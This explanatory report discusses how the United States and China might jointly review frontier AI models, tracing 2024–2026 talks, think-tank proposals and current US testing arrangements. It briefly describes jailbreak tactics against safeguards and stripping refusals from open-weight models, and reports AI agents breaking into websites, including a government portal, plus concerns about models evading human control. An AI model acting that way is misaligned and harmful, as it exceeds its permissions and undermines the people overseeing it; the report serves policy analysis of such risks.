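# Bilateral AI model review between the United States and China: what it would assess and how it could work

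## What is a bilateral model review, and how far have the United States and China got?

In a bilateral AI model review, the United States and China would assess advanced AI models together, or assess each other's, for risks that both governments consider unacceptable. The review would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, most of which come from American and Chinese companies. No such arrangement exists, though outside experts have published proposals for one. By early December 2026, the two governments had an official dialogue on AI, a plan for a communication line to warn each other of serious incidents, and an American statement that the two sides expected to compare how they test models before release. How close this comes to a review depends on what testers do with a model and how much of that work each government would let the other see.

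### What testers measure

A model evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Testers pick a risk, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and write tasks that stand in for it because they can't test the real event. They set which tools the model has, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. Then they run the model, score its output and compare the score with a threshold, the level at which a company or government has said the risk would require action. An evaluation done before the model is released to customers or the public is a pre-deployment review.

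An evaluation can test a model's capability, its safeguards or its behaviour. A capability test shows what the model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. In cybersecurity, testers might put the model in a practice network and count the machines it breaks into. In biology, they might ask it to find the fault in a laboratory procedure, then compare its answers with those of specialists. The most important results here concern dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help cause mass harm. Testers usually want the model's safeguards switched off for this work so that they can measure its underlying abilities.

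Those protections, called safeguards, are trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on who gets access. Testers try to get past them by disguising a harmful request, splitting it into innocent-looking pieces or persisting over a long conversation, and they record how often, or after how many hours of effort, they succeed. A company can sometimes justify releasing a very capable model because its safeguards hold. That argument is much weaker for a model with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because a user with modest skill can remove the refusals.

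Behaviour is what the model does when nobody has asked for harm. Reviewers would check whether it stays within its permissions, reports its own work honestly, and acts the same way when it appears to be under test. This has become a practical problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks online with little supervision. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP preview of the autumn talks published in The Straits Times. A capability test could have shown that such agents were able to break in, but not that they would.

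Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on one attempt in ten. A tester who allows a single attempt will usually record a failure, while one who allows ten independent attempts has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one success. Better tools, more time or a specialist's prompts also raise the score, so a low score shows only that the team did not find the ability with the effort it made. An American and a Chinese team could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either cheating, and a team with a reason to go easy could report a reassuringly low score without lying.

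### Five levels of cooperation

Two governments could cooperate on such tests to very different degrees. The following scale runs from the least demanding to the most.

1. Exchanging test methods. Each government explains how it tests: which risks, what sort of tasks, under what conditions, and what result counts as a failure. No model and no score crosses the border. Even here there are limits, because a detailed set of questions about weapons is itself dangerous, and the exchange would probably cover the design of a test and leave out its contents.

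2. Sharing results on one's own models. The American side tells the Chinese side how American models scored, and the Chinese side does the same. Each has to take the other's figures on trust, having seen neither the model nor the test run.

3. Running the same tests in parallel. The two sides agree on one set of tasks and one set of conditions, and each runs them at home on its own models. The scores become comparable, within the limits of chance. If one model solves 20 of 50 tasks and another solves 26, the gap is 12 percentage points, but the standard error of that gap is about 10 points, so luck alone would produce a difference as large more than one time in five. And the figures still rest on trust, since each side watches only its own run.

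4. Reciprocal testing. Each country tests the other's models, through a company's online interface, inside a secure facility, or with a copy of the weights. A government no longer depends on its rival's word. In return, it has to let that rival's testers examine its own companies' products, perhaps before release.

5. A joint decision before release. Both governments look at the results and settle together whether a model may go out, or on what conditions. For this they need a shared threshold, and each acquires a say over the other's companies.

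The hardest step is from parallel tests at home (level 3) to reciprocal testing (level 4), because a government must then give its rival access to a model. Before then, either side could withdraw having disclosed little more than some figures and some professional know-how. The step to a joint decision (level 5) is also hard, but more because of sovereignty than secrecy, and a government might refuse it even if it had no secrets to protect. Mutual recognition means that each country accepts the other's test results or certificates in place of its own. Governments could give shared results this legal effect at several of these levels, but it would make little sense before both had at least run the same tests.

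Laboratories in the United States and China can download and test the other country's open-weight models without asking permission. A government can therefore learn some of what it would learn from reciprocal testing without any cooperation, but only after a model has been released.

Some kinds of agreement fall outside the scale because they don't require testing any model, such as a hotline for accidents or a promise about how armies will use AI. Both may be valuable, perhaps more so in a crisis than anything on the scale. Most of what the two governments have agreed is of this kind.

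### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

Officials of the two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two specialists in technology policy, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the diplomat in charge of North American and Oceanian affairs at the foreign ministry, led the Chinese one. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of the technology, while the Chinese also used the meeting to object to American technology restrictions. The White House afterwards complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The two delegations compared their general approaches to risk, which is at best a preliminary to exchanging test methods (level 1), and they did not hold a second round before President Joe Biden left office.

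The other result of the Biden years was narrower and has lasted better. In November 2024, as Centrum.cz recalled in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. This is a promise about use, so it falls outside the scale. Neither government has to show the other anything to make it, and neither can easily check that the other keeps it.

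AI returned to the agenda when President Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, his Treasury Secretary, said in a television interview on 14 May that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models out of the hands of "non-state bad actors", which would include terrorists and criminals. He also said that Beijing was willing to talk because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026). The protocol would have come close to level 1 on the scale, though it was more about safeguards than tests. It was still a plan, and its focus was convenient because both governments fear non-state actors.

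The summit did lead to an agreement to open new talks on AI safety. In July, former US officials argued that the talks would serve US interests by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. If they are right, even talks, the bottom of the scale, can give each side some useful intelligence, so each side also has a reason to be careful about what it says in them.

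### September 2026: a dialogue with two names

The new talks took place within the trade negotiations. On 20 September He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads those negotiations for Beijing, met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York, and they discussed AI as well as trade, Caixin reported in *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, which are standard diplomatic terms and reveal nothing about the content. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline, or "incident line", for AI safety incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss risks and means of communication, according to iFeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*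 (2026).

Four days later He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, described the New York conversation as the first dialogue on AI under the trade-consultation mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. This setting has advantages over the Geneva format, because the mechanism had by then reached its eighth round, so the meetings do take place and the officials know each other. But they are finance and trade officials, and an exchange of test methods, let alone anything higher on the scale, needs people who run tests. AI can also become a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations when both are on the same agenda.

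Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 25 September the White House published its account of what the leaders had agreed, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its own the next day. The accounts largely match. In the Chinese version, the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a China-US AI Dialogue for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House version also includes the channel and the dialogue, which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

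The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House called its forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, or SI Dialogue, and said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News noted in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry continued to write "AI". The difference is mostly branding, but AI researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that far outperform people at almost everything, whereas the Trump administration applies the term to the whole technology. If one government promises to test "SI" and the other "AI", they will have to agree on which models they mean.

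Neither account, as reported, mentions testing. A dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits falls short even of level 1, and the scale does not cover the incident channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also gave November as the time of the next exchange, but the Chinese side was slow to confirm the details. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She referred him to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The Commerce Ministry considered a first dialogue to have taken place in September, whereas the reporter assumed that the mechanism had yet to meet.

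### November 2026: testing practices and "joint guardrails"

The statement closest to a model review came on 10 November, in a speech by Bessent to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to do the same for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The Straits Times carried Reuters' report of the speech as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This matches level 1 almost word for word, but it is only an American expectation. The Chinese accounts from the same months are about views, risks and human control. Bessent also warned against illusions, saying that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

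He also said that the two governments had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, though how it would work was still unclear a week later. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, told AFP that the real questions were how the text defines an "incident" and who would handle alerts on each side. He said the word might cover a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. AFP's preview also quoted Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the other country, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack. A review would make an assurance sent through the channel more credible, because each government would already know something about how the other's models behave under test.

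Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi urged Trump to work with China to head off the security dangers of AI and make sure that the technology "remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account that Rediff reproduced in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought some safeguards, at least on a minimal basis, would be a good thing. When asked what a minimal basis meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, iDNES.cz reported in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

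The next day, back at the White House, he went further and announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", though in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he thought they could cause the United States to lose its lead. He did not say what the joint guardrails would be, when they would take effect or how they would apply in the two countries, as KJZZ noted in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Without those details, the announcement can't be placed on the scale. He could have meant a rule about military use or safeguards that companies would have to build in, neither of which would require one government to examine the other's models. If he meant a common standard that models must meet before release, the governments would need the joint decision of level 5 to apply it together, and neither has publicly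 discussed such a decision.

One Shenzhen understanding did have some content. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that no major military operation should start without a person involved (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would extend the nuclear promise of 2024 to a much wider class of operations. The evidence for it is thin. The understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, as VOA pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting includes the general line about human control but no limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation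 or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Like the nuclear promise, the understanding is about how AI is used, so testing models would not show whether an army had kept it.

### Where matters stood in early December

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a formal session. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, which both sides say touched on AI, could count as an exchange. But around 21 November the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had formally confirmed a separate dialogue for the 27th. It said preparations were running through the trade-consultation mechanism, and officials were settling the agenda and participants in meetings held partly online. UDN named no source for the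 date. No public source confirms that the session happened, so the two sides may not have had the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected.

The incident channel is in a similar state. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's report of his speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and there has been no public sign since then that it works. EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, as of mid-November, it was not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would have to happen after an alert.

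The US and Chinese militaries have standing working groups, each with a defined subject. One on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Even so, progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow. The AI talks have no publicly known equivalent group of specialists assigned to compare tests.

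The wider relationship has held up despite strain. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Beijing called the new rules a breach of the leaders' understandings, but on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for several critical minerals. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* described the extension as a sign that China would keep to the trade truce for now. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

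## Who has proposed such reviews, and what do the proposals ask for?

The published proposals come from think tanks, individual scholars and one state-run magazine. In public, officials have gone no further than Bessent, who expects the two countries to exchange testing practices (level 1 on the scale). Most of the outside experts also propose no more than this, and only a few would have one country's testers examine the other's models. No published proposal seems to set out in detail how the two governments would jointly decide whether a model may be released (level 5).

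The proposals differ most over what should happen when a model does badly on a test. The modest ones would let each government draw its own conclusions, while under the most demanding, a developer could lose access to a market or both countries would have to limit the AI they build.

### Exchanges between experts

AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer made an early case for level 1 in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Foreign Affairs, April 2026). They argued that the dangers cross borders, because one person in either country with the right models could engineer a pathogen, attack power grids or hospital networks, or spread deepfakes that erode public trust. They wanted technical experts from both countries to reach a shared understanding of risk and compare the best ways to reduce it.

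The idea gained urgency on 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, who write on technology policy, responded in May with *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), which called for a government dialogue to build a common understanding of harms and countermeasures without negotiating specific outcomes. They appealed to American self-interest by citing the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who argued that a cyberattack that shut down large parts of Chinese manufacturing would have global effects similar to those of the COVID pandemic.

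After the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander worked out the plan in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution in July. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to share information, plans and research. They would start with a short list of risks: models that help with cyberattacks, models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use, and reliability failures, such as defective code or mistaken recommendations, that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. For these risks, each side would explain how it tests models before release and what it does to make them safer. This is level 1, but MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the two sides would share their "evaluations", which belongs at level 2 if they mean scores as well as methods.

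A bad result would have no agreed consequence. Neither government would adopt a test or hold back a model in return for the other doing so. The proposal's precedent is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi each already wanted humans to control the decision to use them, so their officials only had to negotiate when and how to announce that position.

MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude export controls on chips and Chinese access to American models, the disputes most likely to sink the talks. They would discuss how to make open-weight models more secure but would not press China to restrict them, because almost all Chinese models are open and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. They want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. In their account, the 2024 Geneva meeting went wrong because Washington sent technical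 experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has a similar plan, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that each country should reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and that the two should share some of what they learn. He would start with ways of testing for dangerous new capabilities, such as discovering novel pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator's control. He would welcome binding agreements, but his plan doesn't depend on them.

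Sheehan recognises that knowing how to test for an ability can be close to knowing how to build it. He would weigh a technique's safety gains against its capability gains. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he argues, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because safety and capability have no common unit. Elicitation, or getting a model's best performance in a test, is an especially awkward case because the same skill gets more out of the model in ordinary use. The knowledge that would make American and Chinese scores comparable is therefore also valuable to a competitor. If detailed exchanges look too risky, Sheehan would shift the discussion to broader approaches to testing.

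Sheehan disagrees with MacCarthy and Schonander about trust. In their Brookings paper, they would consider red lines and release restrictions only after the two sides had restored a minimum of trust. Sheehan calls trust unrealistic and also unnecessary. If Chinese officials claim to be testing for some danger, he writes, the Americans can't take their word for it, but a detailed conversation often shows whether the officials have thought seriously about the problem. That is plausible, since a specialist's questions soon expose an empty answer. But such a conversation mainly reveals competence, and a government could understand a test perfectly and still let a company skip it when a foreign rival was about to release a stronger model.

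Both plans have this weakness, because neither requires a government to do anything it would not have done alone. Sharing methods helps if models are unsafe mainly because developers don't know how to test them, but it helps much less if the cause is competition. Sheehan replies that information can also ease the competition, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume the worst. He accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

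Chinese scholars have suggested much the same first step. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, has proposed a reciprocal exchange of evaluation methods. If "reciprocal" means that each side gives only as much as it receives, this would be the sort of conditional bargain that Sheehan and the Brookings authors want to avoid, though it would protect whichever side had more to give. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing has run a Track II dialogue with Brookings on AI in national security since 2019, in which the participants are experts who don't speak for their governments. MacCarthy and Schonander credit it with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting. Experts could also use the dialogue to try out an exchange of test methods before officials commit to one.

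Official Chinese positions are more general. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese embassy in Washington repeated Xi's position on security risks and human control, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. China has also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss that proposal separately, because they want the bilateral talks to leave out regulation.

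### Incidents, pace and red lines

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has proposed a dialogue on AI risks and incidents, modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Under that agreement, American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It sets no binding rules for captains and pilots, and its record is mixed. In 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. In 2022 China cancelled the meetings to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, and they did not resume until 2024.

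An AI version would let the same specialists meet every year, which the present talks do not. It would combine the incident channel with an exchange of information about risks, so it would reach level 1 at most. As the maritime experience suggests, either government could suspend the forum during a quarrel over Taiwan. Companies release new models every few months, so a more ambitious review, required before each release, could not depend on such a forum.

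In September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, urged the governments to take up the more sensitive subject of "loss of control", meaning that people could no longer direct or stop the most advanced models. It wanted them to share their concerns about this and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. Its call to discuss speed echoes *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on safety to keep up. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) assumes instead that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about.

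An agreement to slow development would soon require a model review, though slowing development is not itself one. If the governments agreed to hold back any model that exceeded a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, they would need to run at least the same tests under the same conditions (level 3) to know which models the agreement covered.

The industry analyst Paul Triolo has proposed a crisis management mechanism in which the governments would define red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his list of subjects: AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties or non-state actors. They think this is more than the next phase of talks can achieve.

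Triolo's list includes limits on both models and governments. Testers can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon and whether its safeguards keep out criminals, but these tests can't show whether a government will steal a model or let an autonomous weapon escalate a crisis. So only part of the list could become the threshold for a review. The rest would be promises about conduct, like the understandings on nuclear weapons and military AI.

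### Testing the other country's models

A contributor to Beijing Review, a Chinese state-run magazine published in English, has proposed joint red-teaming and mutual recognition of standards. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a model do harm or give up forbidden information. Joint American and Chinese red-teaming of a company's unreleased model would be at level 4.

The two teams could start with open-weight models, which either of them can already download. That would be much easier politically, and the testers would learn how far their methods agree. But they would mostly be testing Chinese models, because Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their models, whereas the strongest American models are closed. The imbalance could shrink, because China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, according to *How the US and China Can Step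 Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026).

Mutual recognition of standards would be harder, because Chinese rules cover more than safety in the American sense. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan explains in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese policymakers don't want AI to produce deepfakes of political leaders or the "wrong" statements about Taiwan. American officials would not accept a political test as part of a safety certificate, and Chinese officials would not let an American certificate replace that test. The governments would have to limit recognition to the standards on weapons and cyberattacks.

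MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model and that Amodei refused. Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States. Any plan for reciprocal testing of closed models would have to overcome that opposition.

The fullest plan for reviewing models is MacCarthy's own, published on 14 July, the same day as the modest Brookings article. He argues that the two countries are drifting towards banning each other's models. Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, and two US House committees are investigating the risks of Chinese models. Bans would be expensive for American companies. Airbnb reportedly uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in customer service. The analyst Paul Kedrosky reports that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter,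 a service that gives developers access to many models. MacCarthy writes that this cross-border access can't continue without some assurance of safety.

He would provide the assurance through a review of every model before release, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. A neutral technical body would write the standards, and authorised auditors would test models against them and certify those that passed. The rules would apply to American and Chinese models alike, including open ones. The United States would enforce them through the companies that distribute models, such as cloud providers and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which could not host a foreign open model without a certificate. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

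This would be a form of level 4, with a commercial penalty for failure, but it needs less from Beijing than its place on the scale implies. Washington could require certificates for Chinese models in the American market without China's agreement. The scheme would become bilateral only if China ran comparable tests on American models or accepted the same certificates. MacCarthy doesn't say who would sit on the neutral body or who would authorise the auditors, and he describes the certificates for foreign models as American ones.

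A Chinese developer would have reason to worry about whether a review would be neutral. In August, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned about weak safeguards but also complained that the spread of Chinese models among American companies was displacing American open-source developers. Even if the auditor were scrupulous, people with a commercial interest in the result would press for strict standards.

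The penalty would also work better on businesses than on dangerous users. An American company that gets its models through a large cloud provider would lose access to an uncertified one, but a terrorist could still download it from a Chinese site or get a copy from someone who already had it. A certificate that depended on the model's refusals would mean little for open-weight models, since users can remove the refusals. Auditors would have to set a limit on the model's underlying capabilities, and that limit would fall most heavily on Chinese companies, which rely on open release. In the Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander had warned against using the bilateral talks to put pressure on open release.

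MacCarthy's two articles are less contradictory than they look because he treats certification as an eventual goal. Both begin with an exchange of information, with no expectation of an agreement. He does not explain what would persuade the governments to move from that exchange to auditors and certificates.

### Agreements to limit development

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development somewhat and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He favours tighter export controls to preserve the American lead and argues that they would not prevent cooperation on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the talks should leave out export controls, but they object to the rest of his proposal because it would turn the dialogue into an arms-control negotiation.

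McGuire's constraints would be worth more than an exchange of methods if both governments kept them. But as he describes them, they would leave the United States ahead, and China would need a reason to accept that. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't accept a deal on pace that keeps it permanently in second place. He argues that the United States must therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, in which Washington would give up throttling in exchange for pacing. Sheehan, by contrast, would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures merely in exchange for chips, because he thinks half-hearted concessions can't solve a complicated technical problem that keeps changing. A threat might produce the same kind of half-hearted concessions.

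Chan doubts that Beijing sees a need to slow down, because Chinese companies and officials think AI that rapidly improves itself is still a long way off. He told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that a grand bargain or arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reported. He is more sceptical of limits on development than of testing, and he thinks the two countries could cooperate on cyberattacks and runaway systems, which both fear.

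### Company leaders' proposals in November 2026

No proposal from the autumn of 2026 appears to call for a joint US-China review of models for safety, economic and social risks together. The closest in theme is an essay that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted on 22 November. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he warned that superintelligence was arriving, objected to a "handover" of society to AI and wrote that the whole industry would probably have to act differently. Neither that report nor Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) mentions a plan for the two governments to review models, and Expansión noted that Wang did not specify the changes he wanted. It also reported that hours earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI laboratories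 set common limits on their own development, depending on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models.

Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it outlines American legislation that would include independent safety testing and a government power to block unsafe models. Such a law would matter for cooperation because a government can't carry out a joint decision on release unless it can stop a release at home. MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt its existing review of AI-generated content for this purpose. But Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which would be hard to reconcile with giving Beijing a say over American releases.

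### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who would act | Subject | After a bad result | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Singer | Technical experts from both countries | Risks that cross borders, such as pathogens, cyberattacks and deepfakes | No joint consequence | Level 1 |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Government experts, with senior officials | Cyberattacks, weapons, failures that endanger infrastructure | Each government decides alone | Level 1, perhaps 2 |
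| Sheehan | Officials, and unofficial experts on less sensitive topics | Tests for dangerous new capabilities | Each government decides alone | Level 1 |
| Cai Cuihong | The two countries | Evaluation methods | No joint consequence | Level 1 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | A standing dialogue modelled on the maritime talks | Risks and incidents | Consultation | Level 1 at most |
| Center for American Progress | The two governments | Loss of control and the speed of development | Discussion of slowing down | Outside, but would need level 3 |
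| Paul Triolo | The two governments | Red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, theft and non-state use | Crisis management | Mostly outside |
| Beijing Review | Joint teams of testers | Red-teaming and safety standards | Not specified | Level 4, with mutual recognition |
| MacCarthy | Authorised auditors, using a neutral body's standards | All models, for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control | No certificate, so American sites can't host a foreign open model | A form of level 4 |
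| Chris McGuire | The two governments | Limits on AI development in both countries | Depends on the agreement | Outside, but checking it would need level 3 or 4 |
| Salib | The two governments | A mutual deal on pace | Not specified; the threat of throttling is meant to bring about the deal | Outside, but checking it would need level 3 or 4 |

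## How does the United States review AI models now?

No federal law requires an AI company to submit a model for testing before release. Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The federal government reviews models through voluntary agreements with a few companies and an executive order that President Trump signed in June. That month, officials twice changed who could use a new model, once with an export-control order and once with a request. The binding safety rules come from a few states and are mainly about disclosure.

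### CAISI and its agreements with developers

The Commerce Department tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, according to Loesel (2026) in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements on 5 May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the older ones to fit the new administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

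Under the agreements, CAISI staff can examine a model before and after release, and developers often give them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Some of the work can take place in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

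But CAISI can't hold a model back, and under these agreements a developer is free to ignore its findings. The centre's position is also not very secure, because it works under the direction of the Commerce Secretary and no statute establishes it. The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

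CAISI publishes little about the American models it tests. The May announcement gave the number of evaluations but no scores and no list of models. In late 2024, under its old name, the centre published reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It has also published detailed evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. To share results with Beijing (level 2), Washington might therefore have to disclose test scores that it doesn't show the American public.

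### The executive order of June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, followed alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the first draft would have asked developers for access to their models up to 90 days before release. The signed version allows access up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does.

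A developer first asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides in consultation with White House advisers and the civilian cyber-defence agency, using a classified benchmarking process that measures advanced cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

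The benchmark covers only cyber risk. Under the order's wording, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. NIST's director is one of the officials consulted on the design, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

Trump also attached no penalty to a bad result. Designation only makes early access possible, and under one clause the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The developer decides whether to take part and, formally, can release the model whatever the NSA finds.

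The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished in early August. The White House would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would share the work. The government wants versions as close as possible to the public release, which makes sense because testing an early version may not show much about the final product.

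A month later, on 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies were still unsure who would review their models and which models counted. Officials had not let them scan or photograph the final document, so they were working largely from memory. One source summed up the definition of which models counted as "you know what I mean". The framework has no process for reporting incidents to the public. Smaller and open-source developers worry that it will favour large companies with "government-approved" closed models, according to Fortune (2026).

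This secrecy limits what American officials could share in an exchange of test methods (level 1). They could hardly give Chinese officials a classified benchmark that most American companies haven't seen. CAISI's unclassified methods would be easier to share, but the NSA decides which models the order covers.

### The Mythos and Fable case

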